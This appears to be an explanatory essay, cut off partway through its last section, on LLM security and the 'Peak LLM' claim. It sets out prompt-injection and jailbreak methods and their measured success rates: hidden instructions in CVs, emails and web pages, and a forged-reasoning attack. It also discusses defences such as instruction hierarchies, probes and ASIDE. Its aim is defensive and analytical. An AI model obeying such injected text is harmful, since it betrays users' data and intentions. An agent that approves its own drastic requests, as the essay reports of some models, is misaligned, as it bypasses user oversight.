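# Whether large language models can ever be secured against attack, and whether their progress has peaked

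## How language models read text, and what the two claims say

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and businesses use them to answer customers, write software, summarise documents and carry out tasks on the web. People often make two claims about LLMs together. The first is that nobody will ever be able to secure an LLM against hostile text. The second, known as "Peak LLM", is that LLMs are at or near the height of their usefulness or ability. Both claims depend on how an LLM takes in text and where its skill comes from.

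An LLM takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A one-paragraph answer takes a hundred or more of these rounds. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers, and an attack that failed once can succeed on a later try.

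*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a guide for software engineers, describes a chat with a language model as one growing document: the user adds some text, the model adds whatever seems the most fitting continuation, and the user adds more. The document also contains much that the user never sees. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) lists the developer's standing instructions, the user's queries, the dialogue so far, any retrieved content and the model's own reasoning, all in a single continuous stream. Developers mark the parts with labels, called roles, that record where each came from, but the labels are more tokens in the same stream, and there is no separate channel that carries only instructions.

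Telephone engineers once had a similar problem. Older networks carried the caller's voice and the commands to the switch on the same line, so a whistle could act as a command. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recounts that Signaling System 7, a standard of the 1980s, fixed this by giving the commands their own channel, so callers' whistles no longer acted as commands. LLMs have had no such redesign. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that there is no distinction inside an LLM between data and instructions, only ever a next token.

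### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. In a mild case from January 2024, customers of the delivery firm DPD found that its AI customer-service bot would swear if they told it to. The customers did this deliberately, and it embarrassed the firm, which switched the bot off. The Economist reported the case in an article that the programmer Simon Willison quotes at length in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (2025).

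In a prompt injection attack, someone targets an innocent user by hiding instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page. The model then follows those instructions as if the user had given them. David C's example is a recruiter who has an LLM score each applicant's CV against the requirements of a job. One applicant adds a line of hidden text to the CV, instructing the model to approve it for interview. The applicant needs no access to the recruiter's system. The recruiter gets back a corrupted answer, quite possibly with no sign that anything went wrong.

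So the user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, which changes what a defender has to look for. A jailbreaker usually wants something the developer has ruled out for everybody, so a defender can at least try to recognise the forbidden material when it appears. An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary that is harmful only because of who is asking. Ye and colleagues compare it to a request to transfer funds, which is routine from a manager but potentially catastrophic from a stranger.

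People don't always use the terms this way. Willison (2024) complained in a post of 5 March that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Maxime's blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes his definitions, in which jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins a developer's trusted instructions to somebody else's untrusted text. By those definitions, a customer who tells a translation app to ignore its instructions is also performing prompt injection, and the victim is the app's developer. Others define the terms differently or don't distinguish them at all. Lecture notes from LMU (Loyola Marymount University) list jailbreaking as one type of prompt injection, and The Economist offered the DPD episode as an example of injection. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs.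 Jailbreaking* recounts a public disagreement between specialists over whether an attack using invisible text counted as prompt injection. It is least confusing to call an attack a jailbreak if the hostile text comes from the user, and a prompt injection if it comes from something the model reads on the user's behalf.

### From wrong answers to wrong actions

An LLM on its own can only produce text. If hostile text misleads it, the result is a bad summary or a rude reply, which has no further effect unless a person acts on it. An agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it read web pages or mail and take actions. The model writes text that the surrounding program treats as a command, for instance to fetch the latest entry from a list of software faults. The program carries out the command and pastes the result into the growing document, perhaps with a note saying that the pasted part is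 for information only. Then the model continues the document. *Agentic AI and Security* warns that nothing guarantees such notes will work.

Text written by strangers now sits in the same sequence as the user's request, and what comes next in that sequence may be another command. Willison gave the standard example in a November 2023 transcript, collected under the heading *Prompt injection*. A user asks an email assistant to summarise the five most recent messages, and one of them tells it to forward all the user's mail to an outside address and then delete it. An assistant that can only summarise might produce a strange summary, but one that can send and delete mail may lose the user's correspondence. The effects can also reach beyond the computer. Ye and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which an email invitation let attackers locate a target, extract data and turn on a boiler.

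David C suggests judging the stakes by imagining the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. By that measure, the danger grows with each tool a developer adds, even if the model becomes no easier to fool. Suppliers cannot simply leave the tools out, because people want the assistant for what the tools let it do, such as reading their mail. When OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described attacks ranging from biased shopping advice to the theft of private data. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in a statement reproduced in *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025).

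### Where the ability comes from

Developers improve LLMs in more than one way, so anyone who argues that progress has stalled has to say which one has stopped working.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model works through a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, to make the correct tokens more probable. The model learns language, many facts and the basics of programming at this stage. For several years, developers usually improved models by doing more pre-training, with a larger network, more text and more computing power.

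A model fresh from pre-training continues text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. When the scores reflect human preferences, the model learns to follow requests and to decline some of them. A jailbreak tries to get around these learned refusals. When a program can check the result, such as the answer to a sum or code that must pass a test, developers can generate and score attempts in bulk without human scorers. In *2025*, a review of that year, Willison (2025) dates the rise of training on checkable results to September 2024, when OpenAI released its o1 model. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, describes a method centred on mathematics and code and expects developers to extend it to other fields.

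Developers can also use more computation when the model answers, by having it write out working notes before it replies. Each token of those notes requires another pass through the network, so longer notes mean more computation, with no change to the weights. (The notes join the same token sequence as everything else, which also matters for security.) In December 2024, the new dominant story was that model scaling was dead and computation at answer time was the way forward (Willison, 2024). Willison cautioned that the technique helps most with problems that have clearly correct answers, such as coding and mathematics, and that how far it would help elsewhere was an open question.

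People can therefore easily misunderstand each other about a plateau, meaning a lasting fall towards zero in the rate of progress on some stated measure. The gain from a bigger pre-training run could shrink while models keep improving through the other two methods. Models could also improve quickly in programming but barely improve in subjects where no program can check the answer. Someone who looks only at pre-training, or only at mathematics, can report a correct result and still be wrong about LLMs as a whole.

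### How the two claims arose

On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside posted some experiments with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. He had asked it to translate a sentence from English into French, and the sentence itself told the model to disregard the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick it, and GPT-3 output the taunt again. The next day Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, gave the problem its name. He had in mind SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers know how to stop that attack: they pass the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value it will never execute. Willison hoped for something similar for LLMs, then added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult,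 if not impossible, on the current architecture. His doubts had in fact set in within the week. On 16 September 2022 Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits and had no idea how to beat this one reliably. (The Economist's account has him and others coining the term independently.)

The 2023 essay *Peak LLM* took its title from peak oil, the point at which oil production reaches its maximum before permanently declining. By February 2026 the phrase was appearing in corporate marketing, in Salesforce's *We've Reached Peak LLM* (2026). The security claim reached a general readership on 22 September 2025, when The Economist published "Why AI systems might never be secure". Within days, the magazine's *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'* described the inherent flaw, which is that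 LLMs "cannot separate code from data".

The two claims are logically independent. LLMs could keep getting better at mathematics and programming for years while any web page can still hijack them. Progress could also stop tomorrow, which would leave the security problem where it is, or perhaps give defenders time to catch up. Many people discuss one question without the other. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?*, from September 2025, examines whether LLMs are nearing their limits because the answer matters for what universities should teach. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, helped break a dozen published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, so he has more reason than most to be pessimistic about security. Yet in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* he regards both continued rapid progress and an early ceiling as possible. The first cause he suggests for a ceiling is that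 the training data may run out.

Some writers nevertheless derive the second claim from the first. The 2023 essay argues that hostile text will make the models' output worse once everyone who publishes knows that LLMs are reading. One could also argue from usefulness. Willison said in 2023 that a whole class of applications, personal assistants above all, was unsafe to build until somebody found a fix, and David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. If they are right, insecurity rules out some valuable uses, but the remaining uses can still multiply, and models can become much better at them. Insecurity would lead to a peak only if the losses from attacks, or from the fear of them, outweighed whatever the models gain in ability. That has to be argued from evidence, because it does not follow from the fact that models read text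 as a sequence of tokens.

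## What it would mean for a model to be secure

When people say that nobody will ever secure an LLM, "secure" can mean at least five different things:

- No attack on the model exists.
- Attacks exist, but nobody can find one at a cost they could afford.
- Nobody knows of a universal jailbreak, which is one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.
- Attacks succeed rarely enough for the use in question.
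- The surrounding system prevents serious harm even when an attack fools the model.

Testing alone can never show that no attack exists, because an LLM accepts thousands of tokens in any order and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. It is easier to test how much work an attack takes, but how much is enough to deter an attacker depends on the attacker. A month of specialist work would put off a prankster but perhaps not an intelligence service. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes jailbreaking as an arms race between suppliers and researchers. He thinks it may eventually settle at a point where jailbreaking is hard, but not in the near future, if ever.

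If a model has no known universal jailbreak, that only means nobody has reported finding one yet, and someone could at any time. Having no known universal jailbreak is still a useful standard for misuse, because someone who wants help with a long and dangerous project needs many forbidden answers, and a narrow jailbreak that unlocks one may not get that person far. The standard is much less useful for prompt injection, where the attacker may only want the model to forward one email.

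Whether attacks are rare enough depends on what the model is doing, so the same model could be acceptable for one job and reckless to use for another. VentureBeat compared two results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

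Restricting a model's actions can prevent harm even when the model can't resist attack. An email assistant that can only summarise messages cannot forward them, even if a hostile message fools it. Whether LLMs can ever be secured therefore depends on whether "secured" means that no attack will work or that attacks can't do serious harm. The second may be possible even if the first is not.

Limiting a model's tools doesn't help when the text it produces is itself harmful. Rescorla cites a researcher who in 2025 found 18 academic papers with hidden instructions asking any AI reviewer for a positive review. An editor who relied on such a review would be misled even if the model had no tools. Limiting tools doesn't stop a jailbreak that extracts dangerous information either, so the system has to catch the answer before the user reads it. Users of an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can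 download, can leave out the supplier's filters.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppliers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal in a given test. A low rate can mislead, because attackers can try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

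1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through. If the supplier cuts the chance per attempt to 0.01%, 100 attempts give the attacker only about a 1% chance, but 10,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. Making each attempt a hundred times less likely to work means the attacker needs a hundred times as many for the same chance of success. Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an attacker combining several known techniques, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* accordingly treats as a meaningful risk.

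The formula also gives the rough cost of a successful attack. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs one cent, a success costs an average of one dollar at p = 1% and a hundred dollars at p = 0.01%. Neither cost would deter someone trying to steal a company's payroll. Catching attackers can offer more protection. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% risk that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. At p = 1%, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 9%, however many attempts they are willing to make. David C recommends logging failed tool calls for this reason, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. The benefit shrinks if the attacker can open new accounts or practise somewhere the defender can't see.

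A run of failed attacks can put an upper limit on p but cannot show that p is zero. In June 2026 Willison (2026) discussed an email-reading assistant, built on Claude Opus 4.6, from which 6,000 attempts had failed to extract a secret. He thought the suppliers' training appeared to be making these attacks much harder, but that 6,000 failures guaranteed nothing. If p were 0.05%, 6,000 attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only success rates above roughly 1 in 2,000, and only for attempts like the ones people made.

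The same caution applies to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reported on a test from July 2026. Anthropic tried professional attackers' injections ten times in each of 129 browser scenarios, and none succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with the strongest safeguards switched on. The result is impressive, but it is compatible with about 2% of similar scenarios being breakable, and it can't rule out techniques the attackers hadn't thought of.

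The probability of a real breach depends on these rates, but also on how often anybody attacks and what the system can do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes this point about GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. A user's risk also differs from a supplier's. At p = 0.01%, one person whose agent reads one hostile page is very probably fine, but if a million agents read that page, the attacker can expect to hijack about a hundred of them.

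### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that none affects the others. Real results can differ greatly from its predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Given the 4.7% rate for one attempt, the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

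The most likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard cases. If attacks always succeed in one scenario in a hundred and never in the rest, the average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts at every scenario will still break only one in a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, they would break about 63. Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5 operating a computer came close to the first case. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of them succeeded, which is about 15 out of 2,800. Spread at random, those successes would have broken about nine scenarios, but all of them were in one. The attacker succeeded there about once in 13 attempts, far more often than the average suggests, and never succeeded in the other 13 scenarios.

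*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with repeated jailbreak attempts on models that take images or sound as well as text. When the success rate was averaged over many harmful requests, its negative logarithm fell roughly as a power law, a × k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are constants. For a single request with a fixed chance p of success on each attempt, the negative logarithm would eventually fall exponentially, which is much faster. The average success rate approaches 100% slowly because the hardest requests take many more attempts to unlock.

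Attempts can also repeat one another, so a defender who has survived thousands may have faced only a handful of different ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH aimed two automated attack tools at the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tried three unfamiliar attacks on both versions. The version trained on the larger collection was successfully attacked in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and the other in up to 11. The researchers attribute the gap partly to tools that keep rewording a trick that has already worked. The test was small and used tasks already known to be weak spots, but the same pattern appeared in three of its four set-ups.

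All of this makes the formula too pessimistic for the defender. It is too optimistic when attackers learn from their failures, because p then rises from one attempt to the next. OpenAI's automated attacker, for instance, revises each injection after seeing how a simulated agent responds to it. In the Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH experiment, ready-made attacks succeeded on less than half a percent of attempts, on average, against agents that the team had hardened with its own method. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for around 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. (Those two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the second counts tasks broken and not attempts, so learning explains only part of the difference.)

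### What OpenAI, the NCSC and Schneier have claimed

Three public statements about prompt injection are often quoted as admissions that nobody can secure LLMs, but they are narrower and more qualified than the quotations suggest.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams on the web, and states that the nature of the problem makes "deterministic security guarantees challenging". So OpenAI doesn't expect to build a model that no attack can beat. It aims to make successful attacks harder and rarer, by working to "continuously raise the cost of exploitation" and to let people trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) adds that designers should limit the effect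 of manipulation even if some attacks succeed.

In an article for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published on 8 December, two weeks before OpenAI's first statement, David C writes that there is "a good chance prompt injection will never be properly mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. He prefers to call the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that an LLM can always be confused, so people can only hope to make attacks less likely or less harmful. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. His wording is not quite consistent, since "inherently" rules out the remedy that "a good chance" leaves possible.

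Schneier's position varies more. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, which he wrote with Barath Raghavan and posted on Schneier on Security on 22 January 2026, calls prompt injection "an unsolvable problem". A paragraph later they write "We honestly don't know" whether anyone can build an immune LLM that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through the same channel. The two statements are consistent if "unsolvable" applies only to today's models, for which the essay does rule out general safeguards. But on 31 July, in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) wrote that we know prevention to be "impossible in the general case", though people are getting much better at blocking prompt injection in specific cases. He had just quoted Anthropic's figures for the Gray Swan benchmark, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of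 the time against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against its predecessor. A reader objected in the comments that the paper behind the impossibility claim dealt with jailbreaks and didn't prove anything so broad about prompt injection.

### The comparisons with SQL injection and with fraud

The strongest kind of security makes an attack impossible, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection. They pass the visitor's text to the database separately from the SQL command, so p is zero for this particular attack, however many times an attacker tries. LLMs have no equivalent. Developers can mark text as data or train the model to give it less weight, and both may make p very small, but more attempts still improve the attacker's odds. Blocking known phrases is weaker still because, as David C points out, there are infinitely many ways to reword an attack.

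However, even a complete remedy protects only those who use it. David C recalls that SQL injection, first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the risk. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to better default settings. He fears a similar wave of breaches from LLM applications, for which developers have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

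OpenAI's comparison of these attacks to scams suggests that people can live with a flaw they can't remove. Banks have never eliminated fraud against their staff and customers. They cap what one employee can pay out, require a second signature on large transfers, reverse some payments and absorb the remaining losses. As an example of human gullibility, Schneier and Raghavan describe a man who phoned fast-food restaurants, posing as a police officer, and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. They think LLMs are far more gullible than people. But procedures, such as referring anything odd to a manager, help protect a restaurant, and a business can put similar ones around a model.

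The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading, because training can help people resist scams, which exploit inattention and trust, but only the supplier can fix the technical flaw that prompt injection exploits. That is a fair point about who is to blame, but it doesn't show that the flaw is intolerable. A bank's losses depend on how often its clerks are wrong and how much they can pay out, whatever the cause of their mistakes.

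A more serious objection is that millions of copies of one model share the same flaw. If a trick fools 1% of a bank's 10,000 clerks, about 100 of them fall for it, and the first few reports warn the rest. If the clerks are instead copies of one model, and 1% of tricks work but a working trick fools every copy, the average loss from a random trick is the same, but the usual outcome is either no victims or 10,000. An attacker who subscribes to the same model can also try 100 different tricks in private, with about a 63% chance of finding one that works, and use only that one on the bank. Anthropic warns that a single hostile passage on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, without the attacker having to pick a target.

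Real copies are less uniform than that. They run with different instructions and tools, an attacker often doesn't know which, and chance affects every answer. Against this, Gray Swan was able to assemble 1,130 attacks for its benchmark that carried over well from one model to another, so some weaknesses extend beyond a single supplier. Sharing a model also helps the defenders. OpenAI sent a retrained version of its browser agent to every Atlas user at once, and no bank can retrain its whole staff overnight. (Open-weight models are an exception, because the supplier can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.)

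How well the comparison with banks holds therefore depends on how much damage an attack can do before the fix arrives, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A shop can refund a mistaken purchase, but nobody can make a leaked secret private again. Even after the 6,000 failed attempts, Willison advised against using an LLM in any live system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

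## The argument that models cannot tell who is speaking

If an LLM could reliably tell its user's requests from the text of a web page, it could ignore any commands in the page, whatever their wording. In July 2026, at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ye and colleagues presented evidence that current models cannot do this. They argue that models judge who is speaking mainly from the style of the text, and that prompt injection works because anyone can imitate a style. Some readers drew the much stronger conclusion that nobody will ever fix the problem.

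### Role labels and the order of authority

Role labels began as a formatting trick. Around 2020, someone who asked GPT-3 for the sum of 1 and 1 might get another addition problem, because the model continued the text. People got answers by writing the prompt like a script, with a speaker's name before each turn, so that the text would naturally continue with the assistant's next line. With ChatGPT in 2022, software began to insert the labels automatically. Users normally can't add their own, because the supplier's software turns a typed label into ordinary tokens before the model receives it.

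Five roles are now common. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, the user role holds the user's requests, and the tool role holds whatever the model fetches from outside, such as a web page. The assistant role marks the answers that the user sees, and a fifth role marks the model's working notes, or reasoning.

The labels are also supposed to set how much authority each piece of text has. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank any text from a tool, which the model should treat as information and never as instructions. The model should accept the conclusions in its own earlier reasoning, which would be useless if it had to work everything out again each time. In 2024 OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an explicit order of this kind, called an instruction hierarchy. The order depends entirely on that training, because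 the labels themselves are only tokens.

A model might resist a hidden command because it recognizes that the command came from a web page, regardless of the wording. Or it might have learned in training that requests of this sort are usually attacks, which could still let an unfamiliar attack through. Since both kinds of model refuse familiar attacks, Ye and colleagues measured what happens inside the network to tell them apart.

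### Measuring the role inside the model

Each layer of an LLM represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Ye and colleagues wanted to find how a role label changes these numbers. Real user messages and real web pages differ in wording as well as in label, so comparing them would not have isolated the label's effect. For each model, the researchers instead put each of 250 passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five labels. All five copies of a passage had the same words, so any consistent difference in the activations had to come from the label.

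They then trained a probe for each layer, which is a simple classifier that guesses the label from a token's activations. For a token with activations h, the probe computes a score w_r · h + b_r for each role r, where the weights w_r and the constant b_r come from the training. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s),

where the sum runs over all the roles. The probability for the user role measures how strongly the model represents a token as user text, and the other roles work the same way.

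The team first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning on average, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's answers 5%. The probes had not been trained on conversations, so this was a good sign that they measured something real. The team then deleted every label, and the reasoning still scored 83%. When they labelled the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

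They repeated the test on 200 conversations with four open-weight models. This time they labelled the text as tool output, the label an injected command on a web page would carry. The table gives the average probability the probes assigned to the user role for messages written by real users.

| Model | Labelled as user text | Labelled as tool output |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
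| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The wording of a text affected its score far more than the label did. Changing the label lowered the score by between 3 and 12 percentage points, whereas the last column would be close to zero if the label alone decided how models classified the text. Relabelling had even less effect on the models' own answers, which still scored 85–98% as assistant text when labelled as tool output. Position mattered most for the developer's instructions. Text registered less as system text the further it was from the start, and adding a system label made no difference. That may explain why long system instructions lose their influence on a model.

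These results cover four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (weights). The team did not probe closed models such as GPT-5, whose activations outsiders can't read. In a longer write-up from June 2026, Ye and colleagues add that user and assistant text separated clearly in every model they tested, but that reasoning did so less often. The model in the tomato conversation was an especially clear case. A linear probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so a low score for the true label doesn't prove that the network no longer represents it.

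### From a mistaken role to a successful attack

Ye and colleagues built an attack to test whether the confusion matters in practice. It adds a passage imitating the model's own reasoning, as if the model had already judged the request acceptable. They tried it on six OpenAI models with StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests. The attacker had no access to the weights and made no revisions after a failure. Without the forged reasoning, the requests succeeded 0–4% of the time, as did standard jailbreaks. With the forged reasoning, they succeeded about 60% of the time on average. The two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied more than 80% of the time, and the three GPT-5 models 17–52% of the time. Three models from other suppliers, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2-Instruct and MiniMax-M2, complied 74–92% of the time.

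Perhaps the forged passages simply contained persuasive arguments. The team tested this by replacing the plausible justifications with absurd ones, and success barely changed, at 60% against 63%. They also had another LLM rewrite each passage in ordinary prose, with the argument intact. Success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, changing only the sentence structure cut it to 26%, and replacing a single characteristic two-word phrase cut it to 42%. (The paper gives 61% and 10% both as averages and as results for gpt-oss-20b alone, although it elsewhere reports over 80% for that model. The size of the fall is therefore more reliable than the exact figures.)

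The probes showed a matching change inside the model. The forged passages averaged 79% on the probes' reasoning score, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68%, despite being inside a user's message. After the rewriting, they averaged 29%. When the team sorted all 626 attempts by this score, the attack worked 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Half of the 626 attempts used the rewritten passages, so the trend partly repeats the earlier comparison between styles.

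The next experiment is closer to ordinary prompt injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of credentials. The team kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways, some of which claimed that the user was speaking. Each version was scored by how strongly the command registered as user text. Over 1,000 attempts, success rose from 2% in the lowest-scoring group to 70% in the highest. The versions that claimed to come from the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% of scores. Even among versions that made the same claim, higher scores went with more success. The probes give their reading before the model writes anything, so Ye and colleagues suggest that a defender might use them to flag text whose measured role doesn't match its label.

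This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection, but weaker evidence that it is the whole explanation. The team changed the text and measured the activations, so some other property of the text could have affected both the score and the outcome. All 1,000 attempts used one fairly small model, which was unusually vulnerable. In a separate test with 100 web pages, plain injected commands worked 26% of the time on that model but only 0–2% of the time on the others. Adding forged reasoning raised success to 56–70% on all the models. Ye and colleagues think the others had only memorised what ordinary attacks look like, but they didn't test that directly.

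The forged-reasoning attack has also become less effective. In their June write-up, Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models now mostly resist it, apparently because they have learned to distrust their own reasoning. The team considers this a bad tradeoff, because a model that doubts its reasoning benefits less from it, and people who read that reasoning can no longer assume it explains what the model did. Other attacks still work on newer models. In a May 2026 study that the team cites, automated injections succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% against GPT-5.4.

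Role confusion can cause trouble even without an attacker. According to the write-up, Claude models sometimes produce text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real one. An agent that needs the user's permission before doing anything drastic could then, in effect, approve its own request.

### Does it follow that nobody can fix this?

The claim reached general readers through MIT Technology Review's *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, published in July 2026. It reports the researchers as arguing that nobody can make LLMs fully secure, because roles are fundamental to how they work and no amount of training will completely solve the problem. The argument runs roughly as follows:

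1. A model can be secure only if it reliably registers where each piece of text came from.
2. Models infer the source from cues that an attacker controls, such as style.
3. Training against attacks only adds to the list of patterns that a model recognises.
4. New attacks will therefore always work.

Models clearly need to know where text comes from to resist prompt injection. The need is less clear for jailbreaks, because a filter can block a forbidden answer without knowing who asked for it. Knowing the source isn't enough for security, either, since a model may correctly treat a web page as outside information and still repeat the lies on it. Users also sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a guide to installing a program, so a rule against ever following instructions in tool output would make agents less useful.

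There is strong evidence that the models Ye and colleagues probed infer the source of text from its style, but those models learned to do this, plausibly because labels and style nearly always agree in ordinary conversations. User text carries the user label and also sounds like a user. A model that relies on style will rarely be wrong in training, so training does little to make it depend on the label alone. Developers could train on many examples in which the two conflict, or change the network so that the source is harder to overlook. Neither is certain to work, but the probe results don't rule them out.

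I would put least weight on the claim that training only adds patterns.

The main evidence for this claim is that models with near-perfect scores on standard tests still fail against skilled people who keep adapting their attacks. This shows that training has generalised poorly so far, but not that it can't generalise. A model might also resist an attack without recognising its source or type. An agent asked to summarise a page has no reason to upload credentials, whoever wrote the command, and a model could learn to check whether an action serves its task. Ye and colleagues object that this replaces the user's authority with the model's judgement of what to allow, and would obstruct users who do want to upload a file. That is a real drawback, but a model that checks actions this way is doing more than matching known attacks.

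Even if the first three steps were true, the conclusion would be too strong. If a model recognises only a finite list of patterns, then some attack outside the list exists, but we still wouldn't know how long an attacker would need to find it or how often it would work. Extending the conclusion to models built differently would require a mathematical proof or new experiments. Suppliers can also look for unlisted attacks. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI researchers said they had used GPT-Red, their automated attacker, to find a very similar forged-reasoning attack at around the same time.

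The conference paper makes a more cautious claim than the magazine's opening sentence. It concludes that "Robust defense requires boundaries that survive into representation", and it lists how to build such boundaries as an open question. Ye was also cautious in the magazine, where he spoke of "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable. His co-author Jasmine Cui compared current training to giving models a list of forbidden things, and no list is exhaustive. The two acknowledged that the models in the paper dated from the previous year, but said they had since seen similar results with models from Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The article gives no success rates for these.

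Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who works on LLMs and security, praised the paper in the same article but drew a milder conclusion. He said that suppliers combine training with monitoring and other techniques, and that leading models are "much harder to prompt-inject now", but that it isn't clear this will be enough "for highly sensitive cases". His assessment fits the measurements better than the claim that models can never be secured.

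Other specialists also read the paper differently. In a post of 22 June, Willison (2026) took it as confirmation that models can't separate their own privileged text from untrusted input. Schneier (2026), in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, wrote that models learn to recognise the style of each role's text as well as the labels. Schneier's wording is closer to the probe results, in which the labels had a small effect.

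### Building the source into the network

One possible remedy is to mark every token with its source in a way that no wording can imitate. An LLM first looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "send" gets the same embedding in a user's request as on a web page, so the later layers can distinguish the two uses only from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives each token two embeddings, one for instructions and one for data.

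Their model uses a token's ordinary embedding, e, when the token belongs to an instruction and Re when it belongs to data. R is a fixed rotation that splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotation preserves the relations between words, because all data tokens turn together, and it adds no new weights to train. The surrounding software chooses between e and Re based on where the text came from. For example, an email program would always mark message contents as data, and nothing in a message could change that.

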